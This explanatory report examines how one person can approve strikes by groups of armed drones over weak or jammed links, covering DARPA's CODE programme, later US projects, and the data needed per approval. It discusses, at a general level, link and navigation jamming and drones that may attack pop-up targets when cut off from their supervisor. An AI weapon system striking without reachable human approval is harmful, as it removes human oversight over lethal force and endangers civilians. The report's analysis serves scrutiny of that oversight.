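# Human approval of strikes by groups of drones over limited, jammed communication links

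## What does it mean to supervise armed drones over a thin link?

An armed drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, that has no crew on board and carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Air force crews on the ground use a radio or satellite link to steer the large ones, watch live video from their cameras and fire their missiles, and the link has to stay open throughout. At the other extreme, fully autonomous weapons search for, select and attack targets without a person approving each one.

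A third design, deferral, lies between the two. One person supervises a group of drones that fly, search and plan by themselves but hold each strike until that person approves it. The request and the answer are short, so the group can work over a thin link, one that carries little data, works only some of the time, or both. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes an early public version of the idea. In it, the US military's research agency sought participants for its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. The agency wanted one person to command six or more aircraft at once where an enemy disrupts communications.

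### One strike in three modes

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher somewhere in a wooded valley. It is a pop-up target, meaning nobody had identified it when the staff planned the mission. Here is who acts at each step and what has to cross the link.

| Step | Remote control | Deferral | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The crew steers and points the camera. Live video comes down and commands go up without a break. | The drones divide up the valley and fly it. At most, short position reports cross. | The drone flies a programmed area. Nothing crosses. |
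| Detection | The crew or an analyst notices a shape in the video. | Onboard software flags a shape. Nothing crosses yet. | Onboard software flags a shape. Nothing crosses. |
| Identification | Crew and analysts study more video. | Software suggests a label and the supervisor checks it. A still image and a few details come down. | Software matches the shape to a stored list of targets. Nothing crosses. |
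| Approval | The crew gets clearance under its rules and acts on it. Video and voice or text cross. | The supervisor answers. A short message goes up. | The commander approved a type of target before launch. Nothing crosses. |
| Attack | The crew fires, and often guides the weapon in. Video and commands cross. | The drone attacks the approved target. Nothing has to cross. | The drone attacks. Nothing crosses. |
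| Damage check | The crew watches the result on video. | A drone takes another still and sends it when it can. | People may learn the result only later, if at all. |

Everything under remote control depends on a single video stream. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, describes how crews operate the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper. A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator controls its camera and other sensors. A team overseas handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a long-distance link. The harm from a break in that link depends on when it happens. If the video freezes for ten seconds during the search, the crew loses ten seconds. For a small attack drone that its pilot steers into the target, the same freeze in the final dive can waste the drone, and that is when it is likely to be closest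 to the enemy's jammers.

Under deferral, the link has to work only when a decision is due. DARPA described a cycle in which the vehicles keep evaluating their own condition and surroundings and send recommendations to the supervisor, who approves, disapproves or tells the team to collect more data. In the rocket launcher example, software on one drone might pick out a launcher-like shape under the trees. The drone then sends an approval request with the location, the software's label for the object and a target snapshot, which is a small, compressed still image sent instead of video. The supervisor can approve the request, which releases a drone to attack, or reject it, which sends the group back to searching. If the supervisor wants to see more, a drone photographs the truck from another side and the cycle starts again, but the truck may drive off during the additional wait.

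DARPA's own summary page for the programme, *CODE*, is less specific. It describes a supervisor who approves or disapproves "team actions" and aircraft that engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement". This could mean that the supervisor approves each strike separately or approves a whole plan of attack at once.

Full autonomy is attractive because nothing needs to cross the link after launch. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. A person still makes a decision, but does so before launch and approves an area and a kind of target rather than a particular vehicle. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for putting human judgement in the authorisation of force before deployment, because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An officer can answer for such a decision,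 but if a farmer's lorry looks like a launcher, nobody has the chance to notice the mistake before the drone attacks.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of contact

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less by how sophisticated the software is. A human "in the loop" must approve each strike, while a human "on the loop" can stop strikes that would otherwise proceed.

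In-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons can look much alike on the operator's screen while the link works. When the link fails, an in-the-loop weapon holds fire because it cannot receive the operator's approval, but an on-the-loop weapon can still strike because the operator's veto cannot reach it. For as long as the jamming lasts, the on-the-loop weapon is in effect fully autonomous.

Deferral keeps a person in the loop, and it counts as semi-autonomous under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on such weapons. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon over the last stretch to a chosen target (terminal guidance), but the operator must decide which target to strike. One approval can cover more than one strike, because the operator may select a "specific target group", such as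 a particular formation of enemy tanks, though not a model of tank. The wording may change. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

Officers and companies use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, so the terms are clear only when the task is named. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Colonel Brandon Baker, then the US Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, who wanted to move the pilot "on the loop" over a fleet of small aircraft while a human kept charge of decisions on airstrikes, which means on the loop for flying and in the loop for strikes. The American company Anduril has likewise marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator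 must make the final call on each engagement.

Lost-link behaviour is whatever the programmers set the vehicle to do when contact breaks, for example circle, fly home, carry on searching or climb for a better signal. Prior authorisation is permission, given before contact is lost, to attack certain targets in a certain area for a certain time. The 2023 directive contains requirements on which such permissions could be based. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator.

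It is harder to say how long an approval stays valid. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Limiting the strike to a set area would not settle this, because a different tank could be in the same area.

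The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive had a blunter rule, which barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting and engaging targets by itself if communications failed, unless a person had previously selected them. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies much the same thing, so the change may matter little for a weapon with only that mode. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode generally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, but once it has that approval, the text does not explicitly bar it from switching modes when the link drops.

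### Changing modes in mid-flight

The three modes therefore describe what a vehicle is doing at a given moment, and one vehicle can pass through all of them. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a fictional reconnaissance mission that shows most of the changes between modes. A ground unit launches small drones to find enemy systems on a priority list. Jamming soon cuts the drones off from their operators, who can no longer fly them or point their cameras.

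The drones then fall back on tasks the unit loaded before launch. They visit likely areas in order, while onboard software checks the camera's images for anything on the list. When the software finds a match, it works out a map coordinate from the drone's estimated position. The drone flies back towards where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns. It then sends the coordinate and receives its next task.

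In Corbett's example, the mission starts under direct control, runs autonomously in everything except the use of force, and returns to a person for a decision before anyone fires. The drones never use a weapon themselves; they pass the target to artillery. If one carried a warhead and had to return for approval before using it, the same flight would be deferral. The drawback is that the drone has to leave the target to report it, and the launcher may have moved by the time the drone has flown back.

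Weapons in service also change mode. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it attacks, and gave up control only for the final dive. Its terminal guidance could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed. This was not full autonomy, because a person chose the target. But Just Security also describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously and that armed forces use semi-autonomously only because of doctrine and policy. Their users could stop requiring approval for strikes without building anything new.

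### The crew behind each aircraft

Remotely piloted aircraft need many people, which creates a pressure towards deferral unrelated to jamming. The U.S. Air Force's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* gives a figure of nearly 200 people for each combat air patrol, roughly one aircraft kept over an area around the clock. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, counted more than 30 Air Force career fields among them, at a time when the service was flying 60 patrols. Much of the work is watching. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists a full-motion-video crew of 30 for one 24-hour patrol.

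The Air Force has struggled to staff its drone crews. In September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 authorised posts and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, according to GAO. It also could not keep up with the video its drones collected. When it capped its fleet at 65 patrols, Michael Donley, then its secretary, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* that the sensors were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit".

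In *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020), Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, proposed that algorithms do most of the sorting of raw video and send operators only the objects worth a look. Roper was talking about the hourly cost of surveillance, but deferral divides the work in the same way. A unit that worked this way would need fewer pilots, sensor operators and people who watch screens. It would do much less to reduce the need for mechanics, communications technicians and launch crews, who are also among the nearly 200, so a ratio of one supervisor to six aircraft is little help in estimating the size of the whole unit.

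### Jamming the link and jamming navigation

The other pressure is jamming. A radio receiver has to pick a faint signal out of background noise. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. This depends on how strong the signal and the noise are when they reach the receiver, so a low-power jammer nearby can drown out a powerful transmitter far away.

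An enemy can jam the receiver at either end of a drone's link. Video travels down to the operator's antenna, and commands travel up to the drone, which may be flying over the enemy's jammers. A supervisor may therefore receive an approval request but be unable to get the answer back to the drone. Live video is the easiest traffic to disrupt because it needs a high, uninterrupted data rate, whereas a short message can be repeated until it gets through. European Security & Defence noted in 2019 that large drones tend to have links with strong protection against jamming, while small ones often have weaker protection.

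An enemy can attack a drone's satellite navigation without touching its control link. A drone finds its position using signals from satellites such as those of the American GPS, which are about 20,000 kilometres up, so the signals are very weak when they arrive. A jammer can drown them out. An enemy can also spoof them by transmitting false signals that make the drone compute the wrong position.

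When the enemy jams the control link, a drone may have its exact position but be unable to request approval. When the enemy jams navigation, the request and the answer can both get through, but the location in the request may be wrong. The drone may also be unable to return to where it last had contact. Corbett's drones would be vulnerable to location errors because they calculate the target's position from their own. As substitutes for the jammed navigation, he proposes onboard motion sensors and software that maps the drone's surroundings from sensor data. Shorter messages help only against jamming of the link.

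### Two tests for an approval

Deferring to a human is useful only if the approval arrives in time. The request must reach the supervisor, the supervisor must be free to look at it, and the answer must get back while the launcher is still there, the drone still has fuel and the snapshot still matches the scene. A system that refuses to fire without permission can pass every safety check and still be useless if permission usually comes late. Its users would then have a strong reason to turn off the approval requirement.

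The approval also has to be a real decision, so the supervisor needs enough evidence to tell a launcher from a lorry, enough time to examine it, and the practical freedom to refuse. In *Top 10 RPA myths busted*, the Air Force describes pilots who spend days, weeks and sometimes months observing a person before any action. A supervisor with one still image and several drones waiting has much less evidence and time, and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum, and the government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible.

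Meeting one test makes it harder to meet the other. A second photograph improves the decision, but it uses more of the link's capacity and more of the time before the target moves.

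## What did DARPA's CODE programme build, and what has followed it?

In April 2014 DARPA invited companies to bid for the CODE programme, which aimed to develop software that the armed forces could load onto drones they already owned. According to Military Aerospace's *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), agency officials thought most of those drones were poorly suited to future wars, in which an enemy would jam radio signals, threaten the aircraft and keep moving the targets.

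DARPA hoped that teamwork would make up for what each drone lacked. A drone with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a simpler one close enough to see it. Several drones could view an object from different sides to identify it more easily. A drone with a damaged or basic navigation system could get help from its neighbours, and a group could overwhelm air defences. Losing an aircraft that carries every sensor and weapon can end a mission, so DARPA wanted mixed teams that could adapt and carry on after losing a member.

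DARPA divided the contractors' research into four areas. The first was improving how a single drone flies and handles faults, and the second was improving how a team of drones builds a shared picture of its surroundings and plans from it. The third was designing a way for one commander to direct several aircraft and follow what they were doing. The fourth was a common software framework to keep the commander informed and in control through jamming and bad weather. DARPA planned to spend $54.3 million over three phases, and the work finished only a few months late.

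| Phase | Plan in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2014 to early 2016, $14.3 million: design and critical technologies | Contractors demonstrated the idea in simulation and picked about 20 behaviours for the drones |
| 2 | Early to mid-2017, $15 million: detailed design and first flights | Teams under Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew drones at China Lake, California |
| 3 | Mid-2017 to the end of 2018, $25 million: full missions | Raytheon developed the software further and flew it at Yuma, Arizona, in 2018 and 2019 |

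### A slow link and a missing link

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that under DARPA's technical specification, developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second from the drones back to the commander. That is far too slow for the video that Reaper crews watch, but enough for a small still image every few seconds.

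For the flight tests, DARPA planned to give the drones mesh radios, which pass a message from one aircraft to the next until it reaches its destination. Graphics on the agency's website showed relay drones connecting the group to a crewed aircraft well back from the fighting.

CODE had to work both over a slow link and with no link at all. DARPA's interface videos mostly cover the slow link, while its later flight tests mostly cover operating without a link.

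### From a search order to a strike

By June 2016 the programme had a prototype of the commander's screen. In DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), the commander circles a few drones, says "This is Group 1", then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area". The software makes those drones a sub-team, splits the area between them and gives their earlier tasks to the other drones.

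Scharre describes a video from May 2016 in which a commander uses a screen to order an attack. One person commands four groups, called Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco, each with two to four aircraft. The commander draws a box on the map and tells Disco Group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery inside it. The aircraft fly into the box and begin to search. When they find something, the screen shows a suggested label, and the commander clicks to confirm it. The commander confirms one object as anti-aircraft artillery and another as a Scud, a truck-launched ballistic missile.

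The commander must approve a strike separately from confirming the label. A few seconds after the confirmation, the screen beeps to show that Disco Group has drawn up a strike plan for approval. The request includes a photograph and the software's confidence level, 90 per cent, that the target is an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system. The commander opens the plan and finds a small diagram of the damage that the strike would probably cause around the target. A hospital lies just outside the affected area, and the commander clicks "Yes" to approve the strike.

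This is deferral, with the commander answering separate questions about what an object is and whether to strike it. That gives the commander two chances to catch a mistake, but each question needs its own exchange over the link. On a bad link, the second exchange may take much longer than the few seconds shown in the video.

The commander in the video ordered a search for anti-aircraft artillery, but the strike plan targeted a missile system, the SA-12. The video's makers may have been careless, or the software may interpret orders loosely. In either case, the approval step lets a person object that the order did not cover this target. If the commander had authorised the strikes along with the search and then lost contact, whether the drones attacked the SA-12 would have depended on how the software interpreted the order.

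The damage diagram also depends on the target's position, which can be wrong when satellite navigation is jammed. If the diagram shows a hospital just outside the danger area, a modest error could mean the hospital is actually inside it, and the commander might see nothing wrong in the photograph.

Scharre mentions no break in the link in this video. The video is fair evidence that one person could approve strikes by groups of drones without watching live footage. But it is a demonstration of a screen and doesn't measure how often real commanders would answer in time or correctly.

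### The target that nobody had approved

In a second video, two teams of aircraft, Team A and Team B, set out to attack a surface-to-air missile that a person chose as the target before launch. The aircraft share navigation and sensor data and manoeuvre around threats on the way. When a "critical pop-up target" appears, Team A goes after it while Team B continues to the original target.

Scharre reads this as a change of mode mid-mission. The aircraft were semi-autonomous when they set out to attack the first target, because a person had chosen it, but the commander was only on the loop for the pop-up target. The video is weak evidence by itself, because a short video could leave out the commander's click to approve an attack.

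DARPA's written description makes Scharre's reading more plausible. The interface displays a new plan and its likely effect on other objectives. Then, "depending on pre-set mission rules", it either carries out the plan or waits for the commander to approve it. DARPA was describing plans in general, many of them harmless, such as which drone searches which valley. But if the same setting governed strikes, the two videos could show the same software under different rules. Whoever set the rules before take-off would decide whether a person later had any say over striking a pop-up target.

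DARPA's specification for CODE also left open whether drones had to wait for human approval before attacking. It asked for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset", apparently a set of small images cut from the sensor picture, so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible phrase from the Pentagon's directive. Scharre concluded that the programme appeared to allow for drones that attack pop-up targets by themselves when jamming cuts off the supervisor. But Bradford Tousley, whose office at DARPA ran CODE, told him that such policy questions were for others to decide. On this evidence, CODE could be used with drones that waited for approval, but the software did not require them to wait.

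### First flights at China Lake

DARPA gave the main Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Six companies with Phase 1 contracts, including SRI International and Soar Technology, joined them. The two teams flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a slow drone that stood in for more capable aircraft.

DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) lists direction, altitude, speed and sensors, but not weapons, among the things the software controlled on each Tigershark. Jean-Charles Ledé, the programme manager, said the flights had exceeded their objectives, but those were to get the software framework and test equipment working. He described the teamwork itself only as a future capability towards which the flights showed promising progress.

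DARPA chose Raytheon alone for Phase 3, which had a much harder goal. One person would command up to six real aircraft and some simulated ones, and the aircraft would have to search for, identify and attack targets while an "active, unpredictable adversary" tried to stop them.

### Six real drones and 24 simulated ones

The larger of the two reported Yuma tests ran for three weeks in 2018. Up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft acted as strike aircraft. The testers used a "live, virtual and constructive" environment, in which real aircraft share a scenario with simulated aircraft and computer-generated enemies.

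A human commander gave the group of aircraft its objectives. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft then coordinated autonomously to navigate, search, and locate and attack targets. A simulated air defence system protected the targets, some of which were in the mission plan while others appeared unexpectedly. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then the programme manager, said that the aircraft operated without communications or GPS for "extended periods".

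The commander interacted with the aircraft at the start. DARPA said that when communications got worse or failed, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent to accomplish mission objectives without live human direction".

Raytheon and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took part in CODE's final demonstration in February 2019. Six Tigershark drones flew while a team in a small operations centre tracked them and up to 14 simulated aircraft on a map. During four runs, the team switched on simulated targets, threats and countermeasures to test how the group would cope. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even without communications or GPS.

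According to the announcement, a drone that lost contact with its operators previously reverted to its last programmed mission. With CODE, drones that lose contact continue to share information with one another and can respond as a team to new threats and targets. This is useful for reconnaissance, but the description leaves open whether "respond" includes firing when the drones are armed.

### Did anyone approve the simulated strikes?

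DARPA did not explain in its two announcements who, if anyone, approved the simulated strikes. In the 2018 tests, the aircraft attacked planned and pop-up targets in scenarios without communications. A person could have approved the planned targets before take-off, but could not have picked out the pop-up ones.

The commander may have authorised certain kinds of target in a certain area beforehand, the aircraft may have requested approval whenever the link returned, or they may have chosen the pop-up targets themselves, as they seem to do in the second video. DARPA's phrase about "mission plan intent" fits prior authorisation or selection by the aircraft better than requests over the link, because the aircraft apparently continued with information they already had. But "intent" could mean a strict list of permitted targets or a loose order to clear an area.

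If the aircraft did not wait for an answer, the Yuma tests are mainly evidence for an alternative to deferral. They still support part of the case for deferral, because CODE's aircraft could evidently stay together and keep working when the link dropped. A group that scatters or goes home whenever that happens will not be near the target when approval arrives. But the tests do not show how many targets a force would lose if each strike had to wait for approval.

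The strikes in the 2019 demonstration were also simulated, as were their targets. A simulated rocket launcher is hidden under trees or easily mistaken for a farmer's lorry only if the testers design it that way. The announcements do not report how well the software recognised targets.

The testers may have simulated some or all of the jamming too. The Applied Physics Laboratory's network generated threats and their effects for the aircraft to handle. Software can disconnect and reconnect a drone at chosen moments, but deferral has to be shown to work on the much messier link a real jammer can leave, where, for example, one message in five gets through, or the request arrives and the answer does not.

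Speed is a less obvious problem. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, and the testers scaled down the simulated threats to match. This is a sensible way to try out tactics cheaply, but it does not change how long a person takes to make a decision. If a commander needs 20 seconds to study a photograph, a drone ten times as fast covers ten times the distance while it waits. Any human approvals at Yuma would therefore have taken up a much smaller share of the action than they would in combat.

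DARPA's announcements give no figures for how many requests reached the commander, how long the answers took, how many targets moved in the meantime, how often the commander refused, or how many refusals were right. A proper test of deferral would record all of these. The simplest design would be to fly the same missions with and without an approval rule and compare the results.

DARPA planned to end its part in CODE in 2019 and hand the software to Naval Air Systems Command, which had already built a repository of the algorithms. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the command's aircraft division, offered the rest of the Department of Defense the software and a place to develop it. The later projects also aim to put one person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles, but their builders describe using software other than CODE's.

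### Uncrewed jets beside a fighter

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to work with crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. The Air Force selects the mission software separately from the aircraft, so that it can upgrade one without redesigning the other. CODE's developers had similarly wanted to be able to move their software between aircraft.

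In February 2026, GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft arm of General Atomics, announced the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission, flown with software from Collins Aerospace. "Semi-autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flew, whereas the Pentagon's directive uses the term to describe who selects the targets. Two weeks later, Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reported the first flight of the company's Hivemind software on that aircraft, which handled changes to its mission in the air.

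In June the Air Force gave Shield AI a production contract. Shield AI (2026) describes the work as several autonomous aircraft operating together "under human supervision", which could mean that a person approves each shot or only watches as the aircraft fire. The company's announcement does not cover strike approval or what happens when the aircraft lose contact.

A better clue comes from a missile test in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a digital target. Earlier flights had carried an inert missile to check how the aircraft handled. The testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The mention of an operator's commands suggests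 that a person ordered the shot. The test also went further than Yuma because a real missile left the aircraft, although the target was again imaginary.

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). F-22s are to be the Air Force's first airborne controllers for these drones (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The pilot gave the drone high-level tactical orders instead of steering it. Its onboard software interpreted and carried out these orders, which included simulated combat tasks (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, drawing on the Air Force's release).

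In CODE, DARPA tried to overcome jamming by making messages small enough for a poor link to a distant commander. A pilot flying near the drones can instead use a shorter link, which is harder to jam. But the pilot must also fly a fighter, possibly within reach of the enemy, and so has less time to study evidence. The October test involved a single drone, so it gives little idea of how many approval requests such a pilot could handle.

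Later that month, on 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). CODE's approval screen would need changes for that kind of fight, because there may be no useful photograph to send at such distances. A supervisor would usually judge a radar track and whatever else is known about the other aircraft.

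The rules for approving shots may still be undecided. Members of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit have flown the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The purpose is to let operators experiment early and shape tactics and procedures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

### A relay in the air

Shield AI has also tested Hivemind on other aircraft. In December 2025 it flew two BQM-177As, jets that the US Navy normally uses as targets. According to Shield AI (2026), the jets and a simulated F-18 defended patrol positions against computer-generated attackers. The company does not mention who would approve a shot, but its account concerns defensive manoeuvres, so there may have been no shot to approve.

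That announcement says Hivemind can complete missions "without human intervention". A week later, the company's announcement of the Air Force flight said the software completed missions "as part of a human-machine team". Both descriptions can be true of the same product under different settings, and neither helps much to establish who approves a strike.

A test flight by a group of drones in Oklahoma is more directly relevant to limited communication links. Shield AI's V-BAT drone acted as a radio relay for several Hornet drones from Destinus Defence. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reported that Hivemind managed the formation and adapted to new instructions during the flight, and that nobody directly controlled each aircraft.

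This is close to the arrangement in DARPA's old graphics. A relay replaces one long hop with two shorter ones, and from high up it can reach drones that hills hide from the ground station. An approval request and its answer could both travel through the V-BAT. But the relay has to transmit, which gives the enemy a signal to look for, and if the enemy shoots it down, the whole group may lose contact with its human supervisor at once. A formation flight cannot show how an armed Hornet would behave after losing that contact.

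### Orders in plain English

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and another Pentagon group. DIU (2026) asked for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. CODE's prototype could already respond to "Group 1 search this area". The new software is meant to let servicemembers without special training direct a group of air, ground and water vehicles.

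DIU's guidance to companies says the software must work "under intermittent connectivity" and give operators a realistic picture of the link and of what the vehicles are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control", according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026).

The second requirement matters a great deal for strikes. Suppose a supervisor rejects a target and the screen immediately marks it "rejected", although jamming has stopped the message from reaching the drone. The mistake does little harm if the drone is waiting for approval, but with an on-the-loop drone, the supervisor believes the strike is off while the drone is still on its way. An accurate screen would mark the rejection as unconfirmed until the drone acknowledged it.

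In one of the guidance's sample orders, vehicles hold position and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses a named line. An order like that stays in force after the link fails, so it is useful under jamming. But it does not specify what the vehicles should do once the threat crosses the line. They might report it, withdraw or open fire, and only opening fire would need permission to use force.

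Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon group behind the challenge, called the human "the ethical decision maker". He wanted that person always to understand what the system was doing and why, but also wanted operations to move faster. Jamming can prevent the vehicles from reporting, so a supervisor cannot always know what they are doing.

The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced. A Navy SEAL in the office responsible for it said the software put the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) gives a full account of the statement. The statement does not cover who approves a strike or what the vehicles do when they lose contact. The department will publish the results when the challenge ends.

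### Who picked the tanks?

The official video of the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, held on 8 January 2026, shows a complete attack but leaves the human's role unclear. One drone led three others that destroy themselves when they attack. They hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The video's narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software.

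According to Auterion, a person chose the tanks, which would make the experiment fit the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Taken literally, the narrator's words mean that the drone chose them, and someone who saw only the video would probably think the system was fully autonomous. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks first and the leader drone found them again on arrival.

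Scout AI, an American company, has demonstrated an orchestrator called Fury that leaves a similar doubt. A person gave an order and confirmed it. Ground vehicles then hid and launched drones to search for the target. When the drones identified it, one struck while another kept watch, according to iHLS. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes the software as sequencing follow-on actions itself while keeping a human "in the loop for supervision".

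Neither description includes a second approval between finding the target and striking it. If there was none, the person approved a mission and the software chose when to attack and what to hit. Whether the person was still in the loop depends on how precisely the order described the target. The software has little to decide if the order is to destroy a particular truck at a known place, but it decides nearly everything if the order is to destroy any truck in the area.

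| Project | Who approves a strike | Link | Published behaviour after lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Apparently an operator in the missile test; not stated in Shield AI's contract announcement | From the cockpit of an F-22 in the October test | None in Shield AI's announcements |
| Hivemind on Navy BQM-177As | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Oklahoma team flight | Not stated; a formation flight | Through a V-BAT relay | None for armed drones |
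| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | A human "decision maker", with no stated rule for each strike | Intermittent | The software must keep working and show the operator the true state of the link |
| Swarm Forge | One operator designated the targets, according to Auterion | Not stated | None |
| Fury | A person confirms the mission order; no separate strike approval described | Not stated | None for strikes |

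Secrecy may explain some of the gaps in the last column. An enemy who knows that drones hold fire when they lose contact knows that jamming can stop an attack, and one who knows that they attack anyway can set out decoys. But as long as armed forces and companies keep these rules secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a drone always waits for approval or only while the link works.

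## How little data does an approval need, and how hard is it to jam?

A strike approval takes two messages, the drone's request and the supervisor's answer. The request carries the evidence, while the answer needs only the request's identifier, a yes or no, and a time limit. The request can easily be several hundred times larger, so a jammer that blocks one message may not block the other.

### The size of a request

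The picture makes up nearly all of an approval request. The position, label, confidence level and a count of people nearby fit in less than 100 bytes, whereas Scharre puts a usable snapshot of a military vehicle and its surroundings at 10 to 20 kilobytes (80 to 160 kilobits). At the 50 kilobits per second that CODE's developers had to plan for, the picture takes 1.6 to 3.2 seconds to send. If six drones share the link and all find something at once, the last picture takes 10 to 19 seconds to arrive.

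Live video needs far more data. *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* (Ghashghai, 2004), a RAND study for the US Air Force, gave 1.5 megabits per second for VHS-quality video and 6 to 18 for DVD or high definition. Even VHS quality at that rate would need 30 times the capacity of CODE's link for the whole time someone was watching, though compression has improved since then.

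A full radar image is also too big. Ghashghai considered one of 1.23 megapixels, which would take more than three minutes to send uncompressed at 50 kilobits per second. Ghashghai's solution was software that picks out a few small areas likely to contain the target and sends only those. Deferral depends on the same step, so software determines what the supervisor will not see.

A still also doesn't show how the scene is changing. A snapshot of the launcher in the wooded valley does not show whether its crew is preparing to fire or abandoning it, or whether a family's car is about to come round the bend. Nor does it show anyone who was behind the truck when the drone took the picture. A second still a few seconds later would reveal some of the movement, but would double the data sent. Scharre claims only that an untrained person can make out trucks or military vehicles in these fuzzy pictures.

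### Sending less picture

Several recent projects have tried to shrink the evidence further. In *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) combined low-quality video with sharper stills of individual vehicles, cropped from the original footage. The stills averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 kilobytes, so CODE's link could carry one in a quarter of a second. The benefit was small in their pilot, which used 60 frames from a single sequence. Image-recognition software's average confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.166 under the better of two rules for choosing stills, and fell slightly under the stricter rule. The software had not been trained on aerial images, so the pilot is a poor test of the idea. But a tight crop also removes the surroundings, where a supervisor deciding on a strike would look for civilians.

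Another approach keeps the whole scene but uses most of the data for the parts that matter. The coder in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) used 42.4 per cent fewer bits than a tuned competing coder, and software detected tiny objects in the aerial images just as accurately. A similar reduction would bring a 15-kilobyte snapshot below 9 kilobytes, though the method may not help a person as much as it helps detection software.

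*SEG-JPEG* (2026) is designed for people who operate road vehicles remotely. Software marks the important objects in a small greyscale image using reserved shades, and the operator's computer turns those shades back into colours. The operator can find the objects quickly, but the marks are the software's interpretation. If the software mistakes a farmer's lorry for a launcher, the operator sees the lorry coloured as a launcher.

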